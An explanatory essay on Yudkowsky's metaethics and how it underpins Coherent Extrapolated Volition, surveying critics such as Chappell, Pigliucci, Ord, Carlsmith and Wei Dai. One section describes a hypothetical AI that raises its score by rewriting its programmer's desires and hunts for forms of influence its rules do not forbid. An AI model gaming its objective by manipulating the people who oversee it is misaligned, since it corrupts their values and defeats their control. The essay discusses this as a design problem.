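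Muehlhauser found Chappell's reading helpful but suspected that treating "right" as a rigid designator was a trick, even if Yudkowsky didn't intend one. The word might carry absolutist connotations that the theory no longer supports. For example, "the paperclip maximizer is doing wrong" sounds like a criticism the machine has some reason to accept, but in Yudkowsky's theory it means the machine doesn't meet a standard it never had.

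Whether the theory is relativist depends on the case. Altering my brain would not change whether the moral claims I make now are true, and a paperclip maximizer isn't making moral claims at all. But if Bob and Sally's idealized values differ about abortion, the sentence "abortion is wrong" can be true when Bob says it and false when Sally does. That is relativism in the ordinary sense, even though each of them has a fixed standard. Yudkowsky came close to conceding this in lukeprog's thread, where he wrote that people who use "should" are not all talking about the same facts, which creates an illusion of disagreement.

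### Which labels fit

In his later account of extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky classifies the theory in academic terms. He says it preserves cognitivism, the view that moral claims are true or false, and realism, because there is a fact about how right something is. He gives up internalism, by which he means the intuition that a moral argument is valid only if it would persuade any mind. He has also been described on LessWrong as a cognitivist but not a realist, under a different definition of realism.

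| Label | What it requires | Does Yudkowsky's theory fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitivism | Moral claims are true or false | Yes |
| Realism, minimal definition | Moral claims are true or false, and some are true | Yes |
| Realism, strict definition | Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels | Disputed: altering a mind in imagination changes nothing, but actual minds fix what "right" refers to |
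| Relativism | The truth of a moral claim varies with the speaker or judge | Only where people's idealized values differ |
| Internalism | Anyone who grasps that an act is right is moved to do it | No: a paperclip maximizer could know and not care |

When Muehlhauser asked where the theory belonged, Yudkowsky named the philosopher Frank Jackson's moral functionalism as the closest position he had found. Jackson starts from what people commonly accept about morality, such as that fairness matters and that people should generally keep their promises. He then imagines people improving these opinions through criticism until they settle. On his view, "right" refers to whatever natural property plays the part that the settled opinions assign to rightness. Yudkowsky also holds that the result of reflection determines what we are talking about now, but his later account starts from one person's mind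 at one moment instead of from shared opinion.

The theory also resembles ideal advisor theories. Peter Railton holds that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want the actual person to want. Michael Smith holds that the right act is the one we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. Muehlhauser had heard from the philosopher Nick Beckstead that Yudkowsky's view was like Smith's, but he couldn't see the similarity. An important difference is that Smith thinks moral facts exist only if all fully rational agents would converge on the same desires. On Yudkowsky's view, moral facts can exist without that convergence, but two people may mean different things by "right".

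### Four explanations of the confusion

In *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself*, posted on 19 August 2008, Yudkowsky suggested that his readers were confused because they treated "murder is wrong" and "my brain judges that murder is wrong" as interchangeable. He explained the mistake using Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The theorem states that if a formal system of arithmetic can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true", it can already prove P. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that implication for every P, so "P" and "this system proves P" are different statements that can't be freely swapped. In *No License To Be Human*, he made the same point about humanity as a whole, arguing that calling something right is different from saying that humans approve of it.

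Some readers did make this mistake, but komponisto said in lukeprog's thread that he had not. He could tell the two levels apart and still found the theory too relativist, for the reasons Chappell gave. Yudkowsky also overestimated what his favourite example proves. In the same thread, he argued that someone called Gary is asking what will help people have more fun, not what will match the preferences in Gary's brain. His proof was that Gary would refuse a pill that changed his preferences. The user wedrifid pointed out that Gary would refuse it on either account. If Gary wants his *current* preferences satisfied, a pill that gives him new ones makes that less likely.

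Around that time Yudkowsky told a reader who was planning years of work on metaethics that he was unsure what to do about the "partial failure" of the sequence. He still believed he had resolved the main confusions, but that only some people had understood the write-up. In 2012 he tried again with the essay *By Which It May Be Judged*, in which three people find a pie that belongs to nobody. Zaire wants all of it, Yancy thinks they should each have a third, and Xannon wants to give equal weight to everyone's idea of fairness. Yudkowsky argues that fairness here is a mathematical procedure, dividing into equal parts, which we apply to the physical situation. He then observes that no change to the physical world, such as rewriting a stone tablet, could make it right to slaughter babies. He concludes that rightness is a matter of logic, "all the way down", because we can't coherently imagine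 a world where slaughtering babies is right.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci agreed with much of this in *LessWrong on morality and logic* (2013) but thought the conclusion went too far. Logic needs axioms, and it doesn't supply the premise that life and consciousness are better than paperclips, which in his view comes from the biology and culture of social animals like us. A commenter suggested that Yudkowsky would accept this and would say that biology explains why humans care about this logical structure rather than one that ranks paperclips highest. Pigliucci replied that this is inconsistent with claiming that morality is logic all the way down. The slogan is open to this criticism, but Chappell's distinction resolves most of it. Facts about humans determine which question "right" refers to, but the answer to that question doesn't refer to those facts. The distinction doesn't resolve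 Chappell's own objection that human nature shouldn't determine the question.

The second attempt did not end the confusion. In October 2013, ChrisHallquist asked what had gone wrong in *Why didn't people (apparently?) understand the metaethics sequence?*, and other users proposed competing explanations. These came only from people who chose to reply, so they don't show how common each difficulty was.

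A user called Ishaan, who wrote the highest-rated reply, blamed the vocabulary. Yudkowsky reserves "good" for what humans would value on reflection, so in his terms a paperclip maximizer doesn't think paperclips are good and doesn't care about goodness. Readers who use "good" for whatever any agent values think he is claiming that the maximizer has made a mistake. Another user noticed that Ishaan's version leaves open whether other things would be good if humans had different values, while Yudkowsky denies that they would be. Rob Bensinger wondered why anyone was puzzled, since tastes in ice cream have the same two features. His preference for vanilla is a real fact with definite causes, and no argument could make every possible mind share it. The comparison shows that the two claims are compatible, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks preferring cruelty is a mistake, because nobody thinks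 preferring chocolate is one.

In ChrisHallquist's thread, komponisto complained that Yudkowsky argued at length that human morality is what humans would want on reflection, without defending the general principle that any agent's morality is what that agent would want on reflection. Others could not tell whether the computation belonged to each individual or to humanity as a whole. Ishaan admitted that his own summary was ambiguous about this and said that Yudkowsky was too.

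This ambiguity matters more than the choice of words, because the two readings give different answers about Bob and Sally. If "right" refers to each speaker's own values, Bob and Sally may mean different things by it and not actually disagree. If it refers to values that humanity shares, they do disagree, and one of them can be wrong even after endless reflection. But then Yudkowsky needs to explain why a person's word should refer to a standard that they would reject after considering every argument. He would not have to choose between these readings if everyone's values converged after reflection. Muehlhauser, who wrote in the same thread that he was still confused, thought that Yudkowsky assumed this convergence without arguing for it.

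## How the view supports Coherent Extrapolated Volition

CEV has an AI work out how far people's values would converge and act only on what they share, so nobody needs to know in advance whether they would. The 2004 paper starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond, guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. A friend who knows this doesn't help Fred by handing him box A.

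For harder questions, someone has to specify how to get from the actual Fred to the better-informed one. The paper names four directions of extrapolation, each of which asks what we would want if something about us were different:

- **We knew more.** Fred learns where the diamond is.
- **We thought faster.** This covers thinking longer and thinking better. Someone planning to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes might find a simpler way after another week's thought.
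- **We were more the people we wished we were.** Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. His real motive is hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he would be horrified by the plan once his hatred faded, his volition doesn't include it.
- **We had grown up farther together.** The AI models people influencing one another, instead of each person deciding alone in a padded cell.

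The word "coherent" refers to agreement among the extrapolated wishes of many people. A strong and settled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and self-contradictory one held by 60%, so a majority is not enough. The AI needs more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. For example, suppose our distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we can't follow. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. He demoted these rules two days after writing them, because he worried that if the first version required compromise on everything, people would find it too hard to replace with a better one.

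Yudkowsky meant CEV as an "initial dynamic", the procedure an AI starts from and may later replace. The AI would first work out what procedure humanity would prefer, which might not be CEV or involve an AI at all. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop visibly and safely instead of guessing. He also considered appointing a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

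The metaethics posts justify CEV after the fact, but the idea behind them was already present in outline in 2004. Yudkowsky wrote then that he could only take the reply he would give if he knew more, thought faster and so on, and "call it the right answer". In *What I Think, If Not Why*, written after the sequence, he cited both the sequence and the CEV paper to support his view that programmers should not build an AI that values a set of things they happen to think are good, such as libertarianism, socialism or making people happy.

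### From the meaning of "right" to a design for an AI

The argument from the 2008 view to something like CEV has four steps:

1. "Right" refers to a computation too large for anyone to write out.
2. People embody this computation, so an AI has to learn it by examining them.
3. The AI can't simply aim to satisfy people's wants, because it could do so by changing what they want.
4. It must therefore take the question people are already asking and work out how they would answer it after more thought.

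The CEV paper illustrates the first step with a person whose psychology has 245 drives. A programmer who copied ten of them into an AI, even perfectly, would leave out the other 235. The AI might then protect people from harm by taking away their liberty. Yudkowsky adds that most proposals of this kind copy ten moral statements rather than ten drives, and that these statements make sense to us only because we already have the drives.

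For the third step, *Morality as Fixed Computation* describes an AI whose programmer has tried to give it the principle "Do what I want". The AI scores four situations as follows:

| What the programmer wants | What exists | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| X, weakly | 20 of X | +20 |
| Y, strongly | 20 of X | 0 |
| X, weakly | 30 of Y | 0 |
| Y, strongly | 30 of Y | +60 |

The numbers fit a rule that multiplies the amount of the wanted thing by 1 if the desire is weak and by 2 if it is strong. Suppose the programmer weakly wants X, which is hard to get. The AI can score 20 by finding some X, or 60 by changing the programmer to strongly want Y and then making Y, which might be something as stable and easy to produce as iron atoms.

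Yudkowsky considers several repairs and concludes that no patch will work. If the AI ignored the strength of desires, it would still do best by making the programmer want something it could almost certainly supply. If it were not allowed to modify the programmer at all, it couldn't talk to the programmer, since conversation changes people. And if the rules excluded particular kinds of influence, the AI would have a reason to search for others.

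A later commenter proposed a fix that does work against this particular failure. It defines the programmer's values by how things stood before the AI started running, so nothing the AI then does to the programmer can raise its score. This is close to Yudkowsky's own solution, since later tampering can't alter a fixed question either. But if the AI went only by what people wanted at the start, it would preserve their mistakes. An AI built this way in 1800 might have kept serving slaveholders. The AI needs to know how people would respond to facts and arguments as well as what they want now.

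### Q_P, EV_Q_P and Mary

In the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Toby Ord used Q_P for the question that a person P is asking, so that "I should X" means that X answers Q_P. He asked Yudkowsky how Q_P is generated. Yudkowsky replied that this could mean what caused P to have the question, how an AI would find out what it is, or how P would justify an answer to it. His answers were that evolution and culture caused it, that an AI would look at P's brain, and that P would appeal to Q_P itself. Yudkowsky introduced a second symbol, EV_Q_P, for the result of extrapolating Q_P.

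Ord then gave the example of Mary, who values only her own pleasure. Certain arguments would lead her to value everyone's pleasure, and no other argument would change her mind after that. Ord asked whether Q_Mary is "What maximizes Mary's pleasure?" or "What maximizes the sum of pleasure?" Yudkowsky answered that Q_Mary contains the first question together with Mary's responsiveness to the arguments. He thought the ordinary word "should" refers to EV_Q_Mary, which may well be the second question. For Mary, at least, his answer matches Ord's summary, which he had rejected.

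Ord also imagined someone whose values change twice. The person approves of each change by the values they hold just before it, but by their original values they would reject the final result. He asked whether two good changes had made a bad one. Yudkowsky called it progress and pointed out that the ancient Greeks might be horrified by parts of our civilization. Some such changes are progress, but a person drawn into a cult can also approve of each step when it comes. The CEV paper offers a partial safeguard based on what it calls distance, which is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. As distance grows, the wish's power to make things happen shrinks faster than its power to prevent them.

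The designer of the extrapolation must define EV_Q_P in terms of Q_P. Yudkowsky says that a program that lets EV_Q_P determine its own definition either never halts or could output anything. The calculator that computes its own output has the same flaw. Yudkowsky had made the same point in 2004 with a nonsense word, "flongy". People can't find out what it means by consulting a flongier version of themselves, because they would need the meaning to know which version to consult. But a person can consult a version who knows more and thinks faster about what wisdom is, and then have that wiser self improve on the answer.

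The result may still depend on the order in which a person hears the arguments. Yudkowsky thought the order mattered little when people argue with one another, but a superintelligence could search an enormous number of sequences for one that leads the person to the conclusion it wants. His main idea was to have the AI explore all the sequences and look for what they have in common, without trying to identify the best one.

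Nora, an invented example, has no settled view about whether fish matter morally. She might hear an argument that suffering matters equally whoever feels it, or an argument that we have duties only to those who can have duties to us. Whichever she heard first would convince her, and she would then use it to reject the other.

| Argument Nora hears first | Eating fish | Tormenting fish for fun |
|---|---|---|
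| Suffering matters equally | Wrong | Wrong, because the fish suffer |
| Duties are mutual | Permissible | Wrong, because it makes people crueller to one another |

An AI that compared the two orders would keep Nora's judgment about tormenting fish and leave the question of eating them open. With ten arguments there are 3,628,800 orders, and the results may be less clear. If Nora gave up fish in nine-tenths of the orders, the AI would need a rule for whether that was enough. It would also need to know which influences to include. One commenter asked Yudkowsky whether hitting someone with an iron rod counts as an argument. Yudkowsky's proposal avoids having to choose a single best order, but someone must still decide which influences count and how much weight each should get.

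### From one person to humanity

So far the theory concerns Nora alone. The Alignment Forum's page on extrapolated volition identifies "right" with the result of extrapolating one person's volition at one moment. A programmer who accepted only this might conclude that the AI should extrapolate only the programmer's volition.

Yudkowsky's reasons in 2004 for including everyone were mostly about fairness. He thought the programmers had no claim to a larger vote than anyone else, and he didn't want to give people a motive to fight over the AI's starting point. He asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared getting it wrong. He would want them to distrust their present beliefs, extrapolate what they would think if they knew more, and include the rest of the world. They would want the same from him, so he followed the same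 advice.

These are moral arguments, and they are compatible with the 2008 theory. A programmer's own values may include a strong objection to ruling over other people. CEV would then be right, in the programmer's sense of the word, because the programmer values fairness. It would not follow that "right" means whatever humanity's shared wishes recommend. Yudkowsky made this distinction in 2004, when he called the project "just my attempt not to be a jerk" and denied that a CEV would have any moral authority.

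The 2008 view and CEV could also conflict. Yudkowsky imagined that only 20% of people turn out to care about kindness after extrapolation. The other 80% might approve a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, since they would lose nothing by it. On the 2008 view, the torture would still be wrong in the 20%'s sense of the word, but CEV might permit it. When a questioner worried that nothing in the procedure excluded such outcomes, Yudkowsky traced the worry to a belief in inalienable rights, which hold whatever the majority thinks. He replied that an AI could learn of such rights only from the people who believe in them, and that programmers who wrote in their own list would be taking over the world. He would let a Last Judge switch the AI off, but he would not let the programmers steer it.

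Yudkowsky answered the worry about disagreement by arguing that human beings are psychologically alike. They share a large set of emotions, which they hardly notice because everyone they argue with has them too. Many of their disagreements come from factual mistakes, poor reasoning, or impulses they would rather not have, and extrapolation should reduce all of these. He also thought that kindness adds up across a population but hatred doesn't. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, so their wishes cancel, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King wished everyone well, so their wishes reinforce each other.

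The point about shared psychology explains why people can understand one another's moral arguments, and it makes some agreement likely. It gives less reason to expect agreement about how to weigh liberty against safety, since two people can have the same drives in different strengths. The point about hatred works for pairs of enemies but not where many groups despise the same small minority, because those groups' wishes would add up too. Yudkowsky said there might turn out to be nothing humanity wants in the relevant sense, and that an AI shouldn't force an answer.

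That admission matters for Luke Muehlhauser's complaint, in a thread ChrisHallquist started, that Yudkowsky never argued for convergence. Muehlhauser accepted that Yudkowsky had shown how something like moral realism could be true in a purely physical world, but saw no argument that it *is* true, which might depend on convergence. Rob Bensinger asserted in the same thread that some arguments would compel every adult human of sound mind, but that claim itself needs support. The objection weakens CEV less than it weakens the metaethics, because CEV leaves the AI to find out how much convergence there is and has it do little if there is little.

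### If the extrapolation doesn't cohere

Convergence could fail even within one person. Yudkowsky had identified "right" with a person's extrapolated values only to the extent that the extrapolation is coherent. Suppose different ways of extrapolating Nora's values agree about nothing. Then her word "right" refers to nothing, although she still has to act and seems to mean something when she asks what she should do. Her present values would be a better guide than nothing.

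An AI running CEV can reasonably respond by shutting down and leaving Nora with the judgment she already has, but a theory of meaning has no such option. Its defender can say that total incoherence is very unlikely, and that Nora's judgment about tormenting fish survived both orders. But partial incoherence is likely, and there would then be no fact about whether it is right for her to eat fish. Someone might accept that, but it changes ordinary moral thinking more than Yudkowsky advertised, because people who argue about such questions usually think there is an answer to find.

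Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who also writes about AI risk, examined the general problem in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). He is sympathetic to the view that what you should value depends on what an idealized version of you would value, but he worries about circularity, indeterminacy and passivity. If different idealizations give different answers, you need a standard for choosing between them, and it is hard to see where that standard comes from unless you already have it. A person who looks to an idealized self for instructions may also be treating a choice as a discovery. Yudkowsky showed some awareness of this last point in 2004, when he doubted that a grand unifying moral theory was waiting for us and thought we would have to find the answer "by making the decision". For the same reason, he didn't want a CEV to argue with people about ethics, since they might stop thinking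 for themselves.

### From a theory of meaning to an instruction

Even if every person's extrapolated values were coherent and identical, it wouldn't follow that anyone should build an AI to act on them. The Alignment Forum has separate pages for the two ideas, treating extrapolated volition as a theory of what we should want and CEV as a proposal about what to build. In the Forum's example, a trustworthy AI tells you that after thinking for a while you wouldn't want to eat cows, and you learn something about whether eating cows is right. This AI only gives you information, and one that closed cattle farms would need further justification, including some reason to trust its approximation of what you would think.

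One problem with the approximation is that predicting people accurately might require the AI to run simulations so detailed that they would themselves be people. Yudkowsky hoped that rougher predictions about humanity as a whole would be enough, at least for what he called emergency first aid. He also worried that a ban on conscious simulations might bias the results.

Someone can support CEV without accepting the theory of meaning. Yudkowsky tried to allow for this in 2004, when he wrote that if some moral argument would convince every open-minded human, extrapolation would find it. So a moral realist might favour CEV as a way to discover moral truths that don't depend on us, if improved humans would recognise and care about those truths.

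Wei Dai thinks AI designers should take this sort of uncertainty much more seriously. *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (Dai 2025) compares moral philosophy with cryptography. As an intern at a software company, Dai was asked to test a random number generator that a confident colleague had invented, and quickly broke it despite having no experience in that branch of cryptography. Cryptographers learn from such episodes not to rely on their own inventions. Philosophers rarely learn this, because they can accept the absurd implications of their theories. Dai objects only to building highly consequential systems that depend on new metaethical ideas, not to the ideas themselves. CEV still circulates on LessWrong, where a wiki entry edited in April 2026 defines it with the phrases Yudkowsky used in 2004.

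In the comments, Dai explained how the wrong theory could lead to disaster. If moral realism is true, an AI should find and follow objective moral truths, and aligning it with human values would be the wrong goal. But an AI designed to look for such truths would be dangerous if realism is false. Designers who assume noncognitivism, the view that moral judgments don't state anything true or false, may see no need for the AI to help people correct their values, which would be a grave mistake if those values can be wrong.

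One reader objected that cryptographers have well-tested algorithms to fall back on, while no metaethical theory has survived comparable scrutiny. Dai's main suggestion is that designers try to avoid depending on disputed philosophy and, where they can't, explain why the outcome would be acceptable under each plausible position. This doesn't require a well-tested metaethical theory. Dai also favours studying how philosophical reasoning should proceed and supporting efforts to pause or stop AI development.

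CEV does fairly well on this test because it lets people replace the procedure and the programmers don't write in a list of values. On Yudkowsky's metaethics, it would act on whatever people's idealized values have in common. On a realist view, the outcome depends on whether extrapolated humans would find the moral truths. If they all shared a moral blind spot, the AI would act on it, and a human Last Judge would probably have it too.
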